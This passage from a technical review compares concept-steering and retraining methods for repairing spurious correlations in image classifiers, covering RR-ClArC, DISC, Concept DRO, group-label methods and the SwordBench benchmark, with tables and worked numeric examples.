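| Centroid | 19.7 | 1.1 | 25.8 |

No direction worked in much more than a quarter of attempts, and the best method for Gemma was the worst for InternVL. The paper attributes the difference to the concepts. Red paint and a red rose look similar in colour, whereas a drawn square has little in common with a square swimming pool or window. The coloured-shape results suggest that the change of dataset is responsible, since centroid directions could often replace whole objects in synthetic scenes. They don't prove it, because those directions represented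 combinations of colour and shape.

A user who had found that colour directions worked on photographs would therefore have been wrong to assume that shape directions from the same drawings and models would work too. The averages also combine very different success rates. In Qwen, steering away from a star succeeded in 86% of attempts and steering away from a square in 1%.

All three models generate answers rather than classify images, which limits how far these results apply to classifiers. They have no fixed set of classes, so we can't check how steering affects the other class scores. The question was also about the steered attribute itself, while in a classifier such as the waterbird detector the background affects the label only indirectly. Finally, the intervention turned correct answers into wrong ones. If steering along a direction makes a model call a red rose blue, that is good evidence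 that the direction represents colour, but to repair a classifier that relies on colour, steering would also have to improve its accuracy.

### Pictures that move the wrong way

A push applied before the last layer can raise the average score and still move many pictures backwards. Suppose the later layers turn a picture's component c along the concept direction into a contribution to the score of

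2·max(c, 0) + max(−c, 0)

Adding 1 to c raises the contribution from 2 to 4 when c is 1, but lowers it from 2 to 1 when c is −2. Here are six waterbirds, the last two standing on land. A positive score means "waterbird", and the scores include contributions from other features.

| Picture | c before | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 (wrong) | 0.5 | +2 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 (wrong) | 1.5 | +2 |
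| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | +2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | +2 |
| 5, on land | −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 (wrong) | −1 |
| 6, on land | −2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The average score rises by 1 and accuracy rises from four in six to five in six. But the scores of two of the six pictures move the wrong way, and accuracy on waterbirds on land falls from 100% to 50%. One of the two, picture 6, is still classified correctly, so its shift is visible only in the score change for each picture, not in the group accuracies.

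The most thorough measurements of this kind come from language models. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or trait. They applied mean-difference directions at seven strengths and checked whether the model's preference for the intended answer to each question rose with strength. In several sets, the preference fell as strength increased for almost half of the questions. Part of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, even though they had balanced the labels when computing the directions. Questions about one trait could be easier to steer towards A, and those about another towards B. When they changed the prompt's instructions, the sets that had responded well to steering mostly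 still did, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. These models are now old, and images have no answer labels, but a background or camera angle could affect steering in the same way.

Published image results seldom allow such a check, but the per-class results of Chatzoudis and colleagues give a lower bound on how many correct classifications steering made wrong. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32, steering produced a net gain of 345 correct classifications across the 10,000 test images. The ten classes with the largest losses had a combined net loss of 86, so at least 86 images that CLIP had classified correctly became wrong. The true number is probably higher, because steering can correct some images in a class while making others wrong.

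## Using concepts to retrain the classifier instead

Steering changes a representation but not the later layers, which may handle the changed representation badly. In the waterbird example, projecting out the contaminated background direction left a quantity with the right sign for all four kinds of picture, but the old head gave it a negative weight and misclassified them all. Retraining the head after the projection would make the weight positive and all four predictions correct. The common pictures would still have scores close to zero, so noise would cause many errors on them.

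### Penalising the slope along an artifact direction

RR-ClArC, which Delzer and Bender compared with projection, comes from Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*. They compute a pattern-based artifact direction v at the last convolutional layer and freeze all weights up to that layer, so that v stays valid. They then fine-tune the remaining layers for ten epochs with an extra loss,

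L = (∇f(h) · v)²

Here f(h) is the output score for representation h, and the bracket contains the slope of f along v. For a linear head, the gradient is w, so the loss is (wᵀv)², which is zero only when w is perpendicular to v. Projection imposes the same condition, but fine-tuning can also adjust the rest of w and the threshold to fit the data. In a nonlinear head, the penalty controls the slope only at the training images, so a larger step along v can still change the score.

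Adding up the scores of many classes before taking the slope would let their slopes cancel out. For example, slopes of +2 and −2 add up to zero. Dreyer and colleagues therefore multiply each score by a random +1 or −1 before adding them up. In the example, the squared sum of the slopes is then 0 half the time and 16 half the time, so its average is 8, the sum of the two squared slopes.

They tested four artifacts: extra brightness in hand X-rays, a hidden message in the least significant bits of skin photographs, a timestamp on ImageNet photographs, and collars in CelebA. The collar bias occurs naturally in the training pictures, where many dark-haired men wear suits, so a collar counts as evidence against blond hair. The table gives percent accuracy on clean test pictures, then on pictures with the artifact.

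| Network and artifact | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, brightness | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| VGG16, hidden message | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| VGG16, timestamp | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| VGG16, collar | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| ResNet18, brightness | 75.1 / 46.3 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
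| ResNet18, hidden message | 81.8 / 56.8 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 66.7 / 52.9 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| ResNet18, collar | 96.8 / 58.3 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 78.2 / 44.3 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, hidden message | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 73.9 / 53.2 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
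| EfficientNet-B0, collar | 96.6 / 58.3 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

Both methods used the same kind of direction at the same layer of the same networks, so this test compares steering with retraining much more fairly than a comparison between separate papers would. On pictures with the artifact, RR-ClArC did better in 11 of 12 cases and tied in the other. P-ClArC, which projects at test time, was less accurate on those pictures than the uncorrected classifier in four cases. Fine-tuning with the collar direction in VGG16 raised accuracy from 82.8% to 92.6%, so the direction was evidently usable, but projecting with it sharply reduced accuracy even on clean pictures.

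Some of the advantage may come from tuning. Dreyer and colleagues chose the weight of the penalty on validation data, whereas projection always removes the whole component. RR-ClArC also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by up to 5.5 percentage points, and it didn't always remove the classifier's reliance on the artifact. In ResNet18, the slope along the hidden message direction was still positive in 76% of the affected pictures, down from 100% before retraining.

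Fine-tuning can also target one class. The timestamp marked the class "tench", a fish, but a classifier may need similar features to recognise a digital clock. Penalising only the tench score preserved VGG16's accuracy on such related classes, while projection lowered it. Reactive correction handles the same problem at test time by choosing which pictures to correct. RR-ClArC added about 20% to VGG16's training time. An older method, *Right for the Right Reasons*, which penalises the network for relying on marked regions of the input picture, added about 73%.

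### Rebalancing the training data by concept

RR-ClArC requires the user to name the artifact. Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, search for it among 224 candidate concepts. They use an image generator to make 200 pictures of each one and compute a probe direction for it. Their method, DISC, then works as follows:

1. Cluster the training pictures within each class, using the representations and predictions of an ordinarily trained network, and combine clusters from different classes into several *environments*.
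2. For each environment, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's weights, and measure how strongly it aligns with each concept direction.
3. Give each concept a score equal to the variance of that alignment between environments.
4. Blend pictures of high-scoring concepts into training pictures of the classes that lack them, without changing the labels.
5. Update the network and repeat from step 2.

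As an invented example, suppose "bed" has alignments of 4, 0, 3 and 1 with the class "cat" in four environments, while "pointed ears" has 2 in each. Both average 2, but the variance is 2.5 for "bed" and 0 for "pointed ears", so DISC blends beds into the dog pictures. The method depends on the training data containing exceptions. If every cat lay on a bed, it would be impossible to tell from the data whether beds or pointed ears define the class.

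DISC uses directions to choose concepts, then corrects the classifier by training it on new pictures. An error in a direction therefore leads to a poor choice of pictures instead of deleting part of every representation. The method also tolerates missing candidate concepts. When Wu and colleagues removed "bamboo" and "forest" from the Waterbirds candidates, DISC selected "canopy", "ground" and "plant", and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.9%.

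| Dataset and measure | Standard training | Best other method | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift (cats and dogs), worst group | 62.1 | 66.0 | 73.5 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.7 | 90.6 | 88.7 |
| FMoW (satellite pictures), worst group | 32.3 | 35.7 | 36.1 |
| ISIC skin lesions, AUROC | 36.4 | 45.5 | 55.1 |

Wu and colleagues compared DISC with twelve alternatives, including standard training. DISC's gain is clearest on MetaShift. On FMoW, its lead of 0.4 points is smaller than the reported error of 1.8. On Waterbirds, they also gave the rare groups more weight in training, which requires group labels. This reweighting alone reached 76.2%, so the concepts probably account for much of the rest.

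DISC improved the skin-lesion classifier from worse than guessing to slightly better, which is still far from usable. The metric is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion, so guessing gives 50%. Every other method scored below that, probably because the training splits exaggerate seven spurious correlations that mislead the network at test time.

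### Letting a direction label the training set

In *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation* (CVPR 2024), Yang, Liu and colleagues use a concept direction only to sort pictures. They call the general approach *Concept Correction* and their main version Concept DRO. They first train a network in the ordinary way. For Waterbirds, they then generate 50 pictures of land and 50 of water, and fit a probe direction that separates the two sets. They compute the cosine similarity between this direction and every training and validation picture, split the similarities into two clusters, and label the cluster closer to land "land". Finally, they train a new network with group DRO, which focuses on the worst group, using these inferred labels in place of real ones.

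The generated pictures needn't contain birds, so the direction goes from synthetic landscapes to a different dataset. It worked well enough for sorting, although the inferred group labels had an average precision of only 76.3% and a recall of 83.9%. These are the results for the worst group:

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 62.6 | 47.7 |
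| GEORGE | None | 76.2 | 54.9 |
| Concept DRO | Inferred from concept pictures | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.9 | 88.9 |

GEORGE clusters the representations without concept pictures and treats the clusters as groups. On coloured digits, where colours form neat clusters, it scored 76.4% and Concept DRO scored 69.3%. On Waterbirds and CelebA, Concept DRO used only 100 generated pictures and came within about a point of the score obtained with the true labels. This suggests that a direction can be good enough to sort a training set even if it is too imprecise for safe projection.

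But the result depends heavily on the prompts. For Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues knew which landscapes the dataset uses and prompted the generator for bamboo, broadleaf trees, oceans and lakes. With the generic prompt "a photo of a water background" and its land counterpart, worst-group accuracy was 53.1%, below that of standard training. If the inferred labels are bad, group DRO optimizes for meaningless groups, which may explain the drop. Prompts for bird habitats gave 80.1%, which is 9 points below the 89.3% from pictures in the dataset itself, though Yang and colleagues call the two results similar. On CelebA, even the generic prompts reached 75.6%. A user without a trustworthy set of labelled exceptions would have no direct way to tell a good prompt from a harmful one.

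### Matching relevance maps to concept masks

Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning uses no concept directions at all. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, instead specify where in a picture the network should find its evidence. A language model lists visible features for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird, and a segmentation tool marks them in each training picture. Together, the marked regions form a mask. The method then computes a relevance map, which is a heatmap of the prediction, and fine-tunes the whole network with three losses:

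- one that rewards relevance inside the mask;
- one that penalises relevance outside it;
- one that holds the network to its own predictions, so that a better-looking map doesn't come at the expense of accuracy.

The training set has only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. The tests use five other datasets: ImageNet-A (natural photographs that standard models misclassify), ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings), ImageNet-R (art and other renditions), ImageNet-Sketch, and SI-Score (objects with varied position, rotation and size). The table gives accuracy for one vision transformer, ViT-B. In the last column, the mask covers the whole object instead of its concepts.

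| Test pictures | Original | Concept masks | Object masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 81.53 | 82.57 | 80.25 |
| ImageNet-A | 16.09 | 26.05 | 24.12 |
| ObjectNet | 35.12 | 42.29 | 41.70 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.81 | 36.69 | 35.95 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.47 | 36.28 | 36.01 |
| SI-Score, average of three parts | 42.73 | 49.12 | 48.61 |

These tests change the dataset, which few of the steering experiments did. The gains are largest where an object's setting misleads the network and smallest on sketches, which have little background to ignore. Accuracy also improved on classes left out of fine-tuning. Averaged over four models, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 8.0 points for those classes and 7.3 points for the others. On ImageNet-Sketch, the classes left out of fine-tuning gained 0.8 points and the others gained 2.4.

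It is less clear that concepts caused the improvement. Object masks produced most of the same improvement, and the two kinds of mask differ by less than the results vary between the paper's own tables. After tuning, ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A is 26.05% in one table and 24.11% in another, and on ImageNet-R it ranges from 36.34% to 48.54%. In an experiment that removed one loss at a time, ImageNet-A accuracy was 24.10% without the concept loss, which draws relevance into the mask, and almost the same with it. Accuracy fell to 19.14% without the loss that suppresses relevance outside the mask, so the benefit on that test set came mostly from ignoring the background. On ImageNet-R, however, removing the concept loss eliminated about 2 of the 2.5 points gained.

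Elisha and colleagues also adapted four earlier methods to the same fine-tuning procedure. On the position part of SI-Score, the best of these, RobustViT, raised ViT-B's accuracy from 34.26% to 39.02%, and the concept method raised it to 39.15%. Because RobustViT uses masks of whole objects, its similar score also suggests that most of the improvement comes from distinguishing the object from the background.

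### Retraining with group labels

A user with group labels may not need concepts. *Group DRO* (Sagawa et al., 2019) calculates the average loss for each group and trains the network to reduce the highest one.

*Just Train Twice*, or JTT (2021), briefly trains a first network and collects the training pictures it misclassifies. It then trains a second network on data that repeats those pictures several times. Liu and colleagues use group labels only on the validation set, to choose the settings.

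*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) replaces only the last layer of an ordinarily trained network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fit the new layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group (*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*).

Vitry and colleagues list the three methods' worst-group accuracies, all with a ResNet-50:

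| Method | Group labels needed | Part retrained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Validation | Whole network | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | Whole network | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| DFR | Validation | Last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 |

Later methods don't clearly improve on these results. Yang and colleagues list 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA for SSA (2022), which predicts missing group labels from a small labelled set. For AFR (2023), which retrains the last layer with more weight on difficult pictures, they list 90.4% and 82.0%. The results for both methods use the full validation labels. Differences of a point or two mean little here, since Yang and colleagues list JTT at 83.8% on Waterbirds, 3 points below the figure in the table.

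Kirichenko and colleagues also tested how a spurious correlation affects what a network learns. They trained a ResNet-50 on their own version of Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with the original backgrounds and 93.7% when the birds were shown against plain grey. Even for a network that had seen no exceptions to the correlation in training, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The networks had learned to recognise birds almost as well as one trained on balanced data, but their last layers, which DFR retrains, gave the background too much weight.

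This is encouraging for steering, which can work only if the bird information is present. But retraining the last layer is also a strong baseline for steering, because it searches over all linear heads, including every one that projection or amplification at the final representation could produce. With enough balanced pictures, retraining should therefore do at least about as well as the best of those heads. This argument doesn't cover interventions at earlier layers or ones that remove a different direction from each picture.

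### Comparing these figures with steering

The best test-time results on Waterbirds were 83.95% for Gupta and colleagues' bias vectors and 63.8% for Vitry and colleagues' flagged concepts, compared with 92.9% for DFR. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the methods because the steered networks were a vision transformer and a ResNet-18, while the retraining results used a ResNet-50.

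The starting points differed even more. Before any repair, worst-group accuracy was 45.9% for Vitry and colleagues' network, 62.46% for Gupta and colleagues' and 73.8% for Kirichenko and colleagues'. A rough way to adjust for this is to calculate the share of its starting network's worst-group errors that each method removes. On Waterbirds, this is 33% for the flagged concepts, 57% for the best bias vectors and 70% for Concept DRO. On CelebA, the figures are 18%, 33% and 77%. Retraining still removes the largest share, though the networks may account for some of the remaining difference.

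The methods also used different information. Vitry and colleagues used no group labels, so the difference between their result and group DRO's partly reflects the value of the labels. DFR trains on held-out pictures in which the correlation is broken, which goes further than using labels to choose settings. But the bias vectors required the same kind of labels as DFR, and logistic regression on a last layer takes minutes on one graphics processor. Someone who has such pictures and can edit the last layer should probably try DFR before a bias vector.

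Steering makes more sense when labelled exceptions are missing. Vitry and colleagues' procedure needs none, although it harmed their digit classifiers. They suggest using it as a low-effort first test before deciding whether to retrain. Steering also leaves the original model intact, which helps if several applications share it or if its owner permits changes to the computation but not to the weights. At a linear last layer, though, that distinction is more about policy than engineering, because changing the computation and changing the weights can give identical scores.

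The case for steering is even stronger when the classes keep changing. A retrained last layer works only for the classes it was trained on, but a correction inside CLIP's image encoder can carry over to new class names, as it did when Joseph and colleagues suppressed text features.

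## SwordBench: sixteen ways of finding a direction compared

The steering methods described so far are hard to compare because the studies differed in network, layer, dataset, type of edit and starting accuracy. SwordBench, a benchmark that Zaigrajew and colleagues published in May 2026, changes only the direction. It gives sixteen direction-finding methods the same representations, from the same network and layer, and applies the same edit with each resulting direction.

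### The set-up

The benchmark uses three pre-trained image encoders: CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on captioned images, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. Each encoder's final layer represents an image as 768 numbers. Zaigrajew and colleagues leave the encoders unchanged and train a small head on top, either a linear layer or a two-layer network, whichever does better on validation data. They intervene only by projection at the final layer. They find the directions using up to 500 images with the concept and an equal number without it.

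The sixteen methods give only thirteen different directions, because the mean difference, the pattern-based direction and FastCAV coincide, and two of them appear a second time in a version that runs on sparse-autoencoder features. The others include two probes (a linear support vector machine, or SVM, and logistic regression) and four methods that need a word of explanation:

- **AurA** keeps only those single neurons that respond to the concept.
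- **S&PTopK** selects a few sparse-autoencoder features and builds the direction from them.
- **PCA** takes the axis along which the example representations vary most.
- **LAT**, short for linear artificial tomography, takes the main axis of the differences between pairs of pictures.

The benchmark uses four sets of natural images: CelebA, the ISIC skin photographs, Waterbirds and the animal photographs of Counteranimal. The CelebA classifier predicts whether a person is male, and the concepts are the other 39 attributes. ISIC has four usable concepts: dark corners, hair, gel bubbles and rulers. Zaigrajew and colleagues also tried MetaShift, where Wu and colleagues' DISC had made its clearest gain, but dropped it after finding that many cat and dog images were mislabelled.

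The benchmark also uses pictures altered on purpose. *ImageNet-W* prints a transparent word over an ImageNet photograph, and *ImageNet-C* adds one of 19 corruptions, such as noise or blur. Both provide the same picture with and without the concept, which natural datasets can't.

### Four measures

*Maximum similarity* is the highest cosine between one concept's direction and the direction of any other concept in the dataset. If the direction for "beard" has cosines of 0.2, 0.6 and −0.9 with three other directions, its maximum similarity is 0.6. The −0.9 doesn't count, although projecting out a direction has the same effect as projecting out its opposite.

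*Cross-concept robustness* measures how well a direction still detects its concept after another concept is removed. Detection accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a random picture with the concept has a larger component along the direction than a random picture without it. Zaigrajew and colleagues project out each of the other concepts in turn, recompute the AUC and divide the lowest value by the original. If the AUC starts at 0.90 and the most disruptive removal lowers it to 0.72, the robustness is 0.72/0.90 = 0.8.

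*Collateral damage* is how much steering lowers accuracy on pictures without the concept. The ideal value is zero.

*Steering disparity* measures how much of the harm remains:

(clean accuracy − accuracy with the concept after steering) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with the concept before steering)

If a classifier gets 90% of clean pictures and 60% of watermarked ones right, and steering raises its accuracy on the watermarked ones to 81%, the disparity is (90 − 81)/(90 − 60) = 0.3, so 30% of the accuracy loss remains. Zero means full recovery, 1 means none, and a value above 1 means steering lowered accuracy on the watermarked pictures. Because the formula requires exact pairs of clean and altered pictures, the benchmark reports it only for ImageNet-W and ImageNet-C.

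### Damage on faces and skin lesions

These are the results for DINOv2. Collateral damage is in percentage points, averaged over the concepts.

| Direction | AUC, CelebA | Robustness, CelebA | Maximum similarity, CelebA | Damage, CelebA | Damage, ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 2.30 |
| Mean difference | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 15.3 | 9.02 |
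| AurA | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 6.13 |
| AurA on SAE features | 0.81 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.23 |
| S&PTopK | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.72 |

On CelebA, the mean difference did far more damage than the SVM in all three encoders: 15.3 points against 0.02 in DINOv2, 17.6 against 0.20 in CLIP and 11.3 against 0.32 in SigLIP. This is probably because having a moustache is correlated with gender. In the training set, 99.96% of people with a moustache are men, compared with about 40% of people without one. A feature that is 1 for men and 0 for women would therefore differ by about 0.6 on average between the two groups, and the mean difference would include that gap. Projecting out "moustache" then removes part of the evidence for gender, which the classifier has to predict. The SVM can adjust for gender because it fits the weights on all 768 numbers together.

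The type of edit may add to the damage. Plain projection can shift pictures without the concept, which P-ClArC's reference point is meant to prevent. Suppose the head's score for "male" is g + vᵀh − 3, where g is +1 for men and −1 for women, and everyone without the concept has vᵀh = 3. The head classifies all of them correctly. Projection sets vᵀh to 0, so men score −2 and women −4, and the head classifies everyone as female. Resetting vᵀh to 3 instead would leave their scores unchanged. SwordBench doesn't include such a reset. Zaigrajew and colleagues also left out LEACE, a removal method that centres and rescales the representations first, because it needs more examples than they gave the other methods. Some of those 15 points might therefore disappear with a better edit along the same direction.

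The ranking on ISIC is less certain because the average covers only four concepts and the margins (two standard errors) are ±2.26 for the SVM and ±6.67 for the mean difference. The two methods did about equally badly in CLIP, at 4.14 and 4.36 points.

### What a low damage score can hide

A direction unrelated to the classifier also does almost no damage. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to a linear head's weights, so projecting it out changes almost no predictions. SwordBench has no random control, but PCA comes close to one in the Waterbirds results for DINOv2. Its directions detected land and water with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.53, barely better than guessing, and did 0.07 and 0.10 points of damage. The SVM detected both backgrounds well, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.94, but did 2.55 and 1.00 points of damage, so damage alone would rank it below PCA.

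On the natural datasets, CelebA and ISIC, SwordBench measures the harm from steering but not the benefit. A ruler direction should be judged mainly by its effect on pictures with rulers, and ISIC would be a good test because its test set reverses the correlation between rulers and malignancy. Rulers appear with 81% of malignant lesions and 31% of benign ones in training, but with 8% and 86% in the test set. Zaigrajew and colleagues report how well each direction detects the ruler there and how removing the direction affects pictures without one, but not whether diagnosis improves on pictures with rulers.

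The collateral damage measure can even report an improvement as damage. If a classifier treats a ruler as a sign of cancer, it treats a missing ruler as a sign of a harmless lesion, and most malignant lesions in the test set have no ruler. Removing the ruler direction could correct some of these mistakes, which would raise accuracy on pictures without the concept and make the collateral damage negative. The two-number waterbird classifier gets the landbird on land right and the waterbird on land wrong, and projection corrects the waterbird. If the two pictures are equally common, accuracy on pictures without water rises from 50% to 100%, and the collateral damage is −50 points. For CelebA and ISIC, however, the paper gives absolute values, so an improvement of this size would appear as 50 points of damage.

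On ISIC, removing some concepts probably raised accuracy. With CLIP, the benchmark lists a method called SAS as the least damaging, at 1.25 ± 8.64 points. If the four numbers behind that average were all zero or above, the margin could be at most about 2.5. Some removals must therefore have raised accuracy while others lowered it, nearly cancelling out in the average. This means the 9.02 points listed for the mean difference could also be a gain or a loss. On CelebA the change is almost certainly a loss, since the test set keeps the training correlations and a gender classifier has little room to gain 15 points.

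AurA on SAE features does the least damage in the table, 0.01 points, but its maximum similarity, averaged over the 39 attributes, is 1.00. Practically every attribute therefore has the same direction as at least one other. Multiplying the AUC of 0.81 by the robustness score of 0.62 gives 0.50, so after the wrong neighbour is projected out, a direction detects its own concept no better than chance. Such directions hardly distinguish between concepts, and they do little damage mainly because the classifier makes little use of the direction they share. Their lead over the SVM on CelebA is only 0.01 points, or one or two images.

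The results for S&PTopK are more favorable to sparse autoencoders. Its damage on CelebA was 0.00 points in CLIP and 0.03 in SigLIP, with maximum similarities of only 0.24 and 0.26. But its directions detected their concepts less well than the SVM's, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.90 in CLIP. In DINOv2 it did worse than the SVM, which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute to a weaker autoencoder.

### Recovering from a watermark

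For ImageNet-W, the researchers taught the head to rely on printed words by adding watermarks to its training pictures that matched their classes. They then tested it on cats watermarked "husky" and goldfish watermarked "church". CLIP lost 42 and 24 percentage points, SigLIP lost 16 and 12, and DINOv2 lost nothing. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 never learned to attend to text because it trained without captions. This fits *From What to How* (2025), which found that CLIP handles spurious correlations better than linear classifiers do, but handles text in pictures significantly worse.

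The table gives the steering disparity for CLIP and SigLIP, using 500 pairs of pictures from all ten classes to find each direction.

| Direction | CLIP, "husky" on cats | CLIP, "church" on goldfish | SigLIP, "husky" on cats | SigLIP, "church" on goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| S&PTopK | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Mean difference | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
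| AurA | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| PCA | 0.18 | 0.13 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| LAT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The methods that did the least damage on faces recovered the least here. Each class has 50 test pictures, so the four drops amount to 21, 12, 8 and 6 pictures, or 47 in total. The net loss that remains after steering is about 30 pictures with the SVM, 32 with S&PTopK, 12 with the mean difference, 10 with AurA and one or two with LAT. The gap between the SVM and the mean difference is convincing because it has the same sign in all four columns, but a single column is weak evidence. For example, SigLIP's values of 0.69 and 0.19 correspond to about four goldfish pictures and one. Zaigrajew and colleagues repeated each test five times with different example pictures, but always on the same test pictures, so their margins don't include the uncertainty from having so few test pictures.

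One possible explanation is that, in both tests, the SVM's directions leave out whatever overlaps with other features. This protects the classifier on faces but leaves part of the watermark's effect in place. AurA did fairly well in both tests and seems the best compromise among the sixteen methods, apart from its uncertain 6 points on ISIC.

A user who chose between the SVM and LAT on SigLIP by detection accuracy would have picked the wrong method. The SVM's F1 scores for detecting the watermark were 0.89 and 0.97 for the two words, while LAT's were only 0.51 and 0.54. Across the benchmark, Zaigrajew and colleagues found that neither AUC nor F1 predicts collateral damage or steering disparity. Pahde and colleagues had already explained why this happens with probes, whose weights partly serve to cancel other variation between pictures. Maximum similarity doesn't reliably predict damage either.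 In DINOv2 on CelebA, the mean difference and AurA had similar values, 0.82 and 0.85, but the mean difference caused 15.3 points of damage and AurA only 0.62.

LAT's success depends on exact pairs, because subtracting a clean picture from its watermarked copy cancels everything except the watermark. When Zaigrajew and colleagues watermarked one set of pictures and used a different set as the clean examples, LAT's disparity rose to 1.3 and 3.6 in CLIP and to 3.1 and 2.2 in SigLIP. A disparity of 3.1 on the cats means accuracy ended about 50 points below the clean level, whereas the watermark alone had lowered it by 16. The mean difference's disparity barely changed, at 0.36, 0.15, 0.11 and 0.22, so the method is much safer for someone who can't generate exact pairs.

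The choice of examples also changed how the methods ranked. When all the pairs came from the affected class, cats or goldfish, the SVM's disparities fell to 0.57, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.49, which leaves about 17 of the 47 pictures instead of 30. Logistic regression reached 0.58, 0.00, 0.09 and 0.25, and did better than the mean difference in two of the four cases. Restricting the examples to one class also helped in the waterbird example, but here the user would need to know in advance which class the watermark harms.

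The number of examples needed also depends on the method and the dataset. On ImageNet-W, the mean difference settles after 50 to 100 examples of each kind. On CelebA, it needs about 300, and the SVM is still improving at 500, both in detection and in how distinct its directions are.

### Noise and blur

Nearly every method detected the ImageNet-C corruptions almost perfectly, but almost none helped with steering. The table again gives the steering disparity, and its last row gives the best result among all sixteen methods.

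| Direction | CLIP, noise | CLIP, blur | DINOv2, noise | DINOv2, blur | SigLIP, noise | SigLIP, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.86 | 1.16 | 1.1 | 1.03 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Mean difference | 0.82 | 1.15 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| PCA | 0.70 | 1.12 | 2.3 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| LAT | 1.4 | 2.67 | 1.1 | 0.98 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Best of sixteen | 0.70 | 1.12 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

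No method solved the problem on ImageNet-C, and all sixteen made it worse for blur in CLIP. Zaigrajew and colleagues write that PCA achieves optimal steering disparity on this dataset, but their figures don't support this. PCA has the lowest value in three of the six columns, yet the best of these, 0.70, still leaves 70% of the loss, and its 1.12 for blur in CLIP means that it increased the loss. On noise in DINOv2, PCA was the worst method and more than doubled the loss. It also caused the most collateral damage there, 0.40 points, although they credit it with consistently the lowest collateral damage on these pictures.

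The paper doesn't explain why steering works less well on corruptions than on watermarks, but the reason may be that noise destroys detail. A watermark adds a misleading word but leaves the object visible, so removing what it added can restore the prediction. Suppose a clean picture has the representation (1, 0), where the first number measures the object and the second measures the noise, and heavy noise changes it to (0.1, 3). The noise is very easy to detect because the second number is so large, but projecting it out gives (0.1, 0), which doesn't restore the 0.9 of evidence lost for the object.

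This also limits what steering can do about distribution shifts in general. A water background misleads the classifier because it is correlated with a class, while darkness and blur have no such link. If they keep information from reaching the final layer, editing that layer can't recover it.

### Animals on the wrong background

Counteranimal is the only natural dataset on which the benchmark measures a benefit. It consists of photographs from the app iNaturalist, split by whether the animal's background is common (polar bears on snow) or uncommon (polar bears on grass). Zaigrajew and colleagues used 37 animals, trained on the photographs with common backgrounds and tested on all 4,679 with uncommon ones. After they merged similar backgrounds, each animal had only one background in training, so the correlation between animal and background was complete.

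That makes a clean direction almost impossible to find. The training pictures for "snow", which include plain white backgrounds, show only polar bears, Arctic foxes, ptarmigans and centipedes. The SVM detected the backgrounds with an AUC of 1.0, but it could have relied partly on the animals.

SwordBench projected all the background directions out of CLIP's representations and trained a new head on the result. Compared with a head trained on the original representations, accuracy rose by 2.4 points with AurA, 2.2 with the median difference, 1.9 with the SVM and 1.4 with the mean difference, and fell by 1.8 with LAT. AurA's gain amounts to about 112 more pictures classified correctly, about 23 more than the SVM's. The gains are small, and the paper reports no starting accuracy to compare them with. Because the head was new, the results may not hold for projection at test time with an existing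 head.

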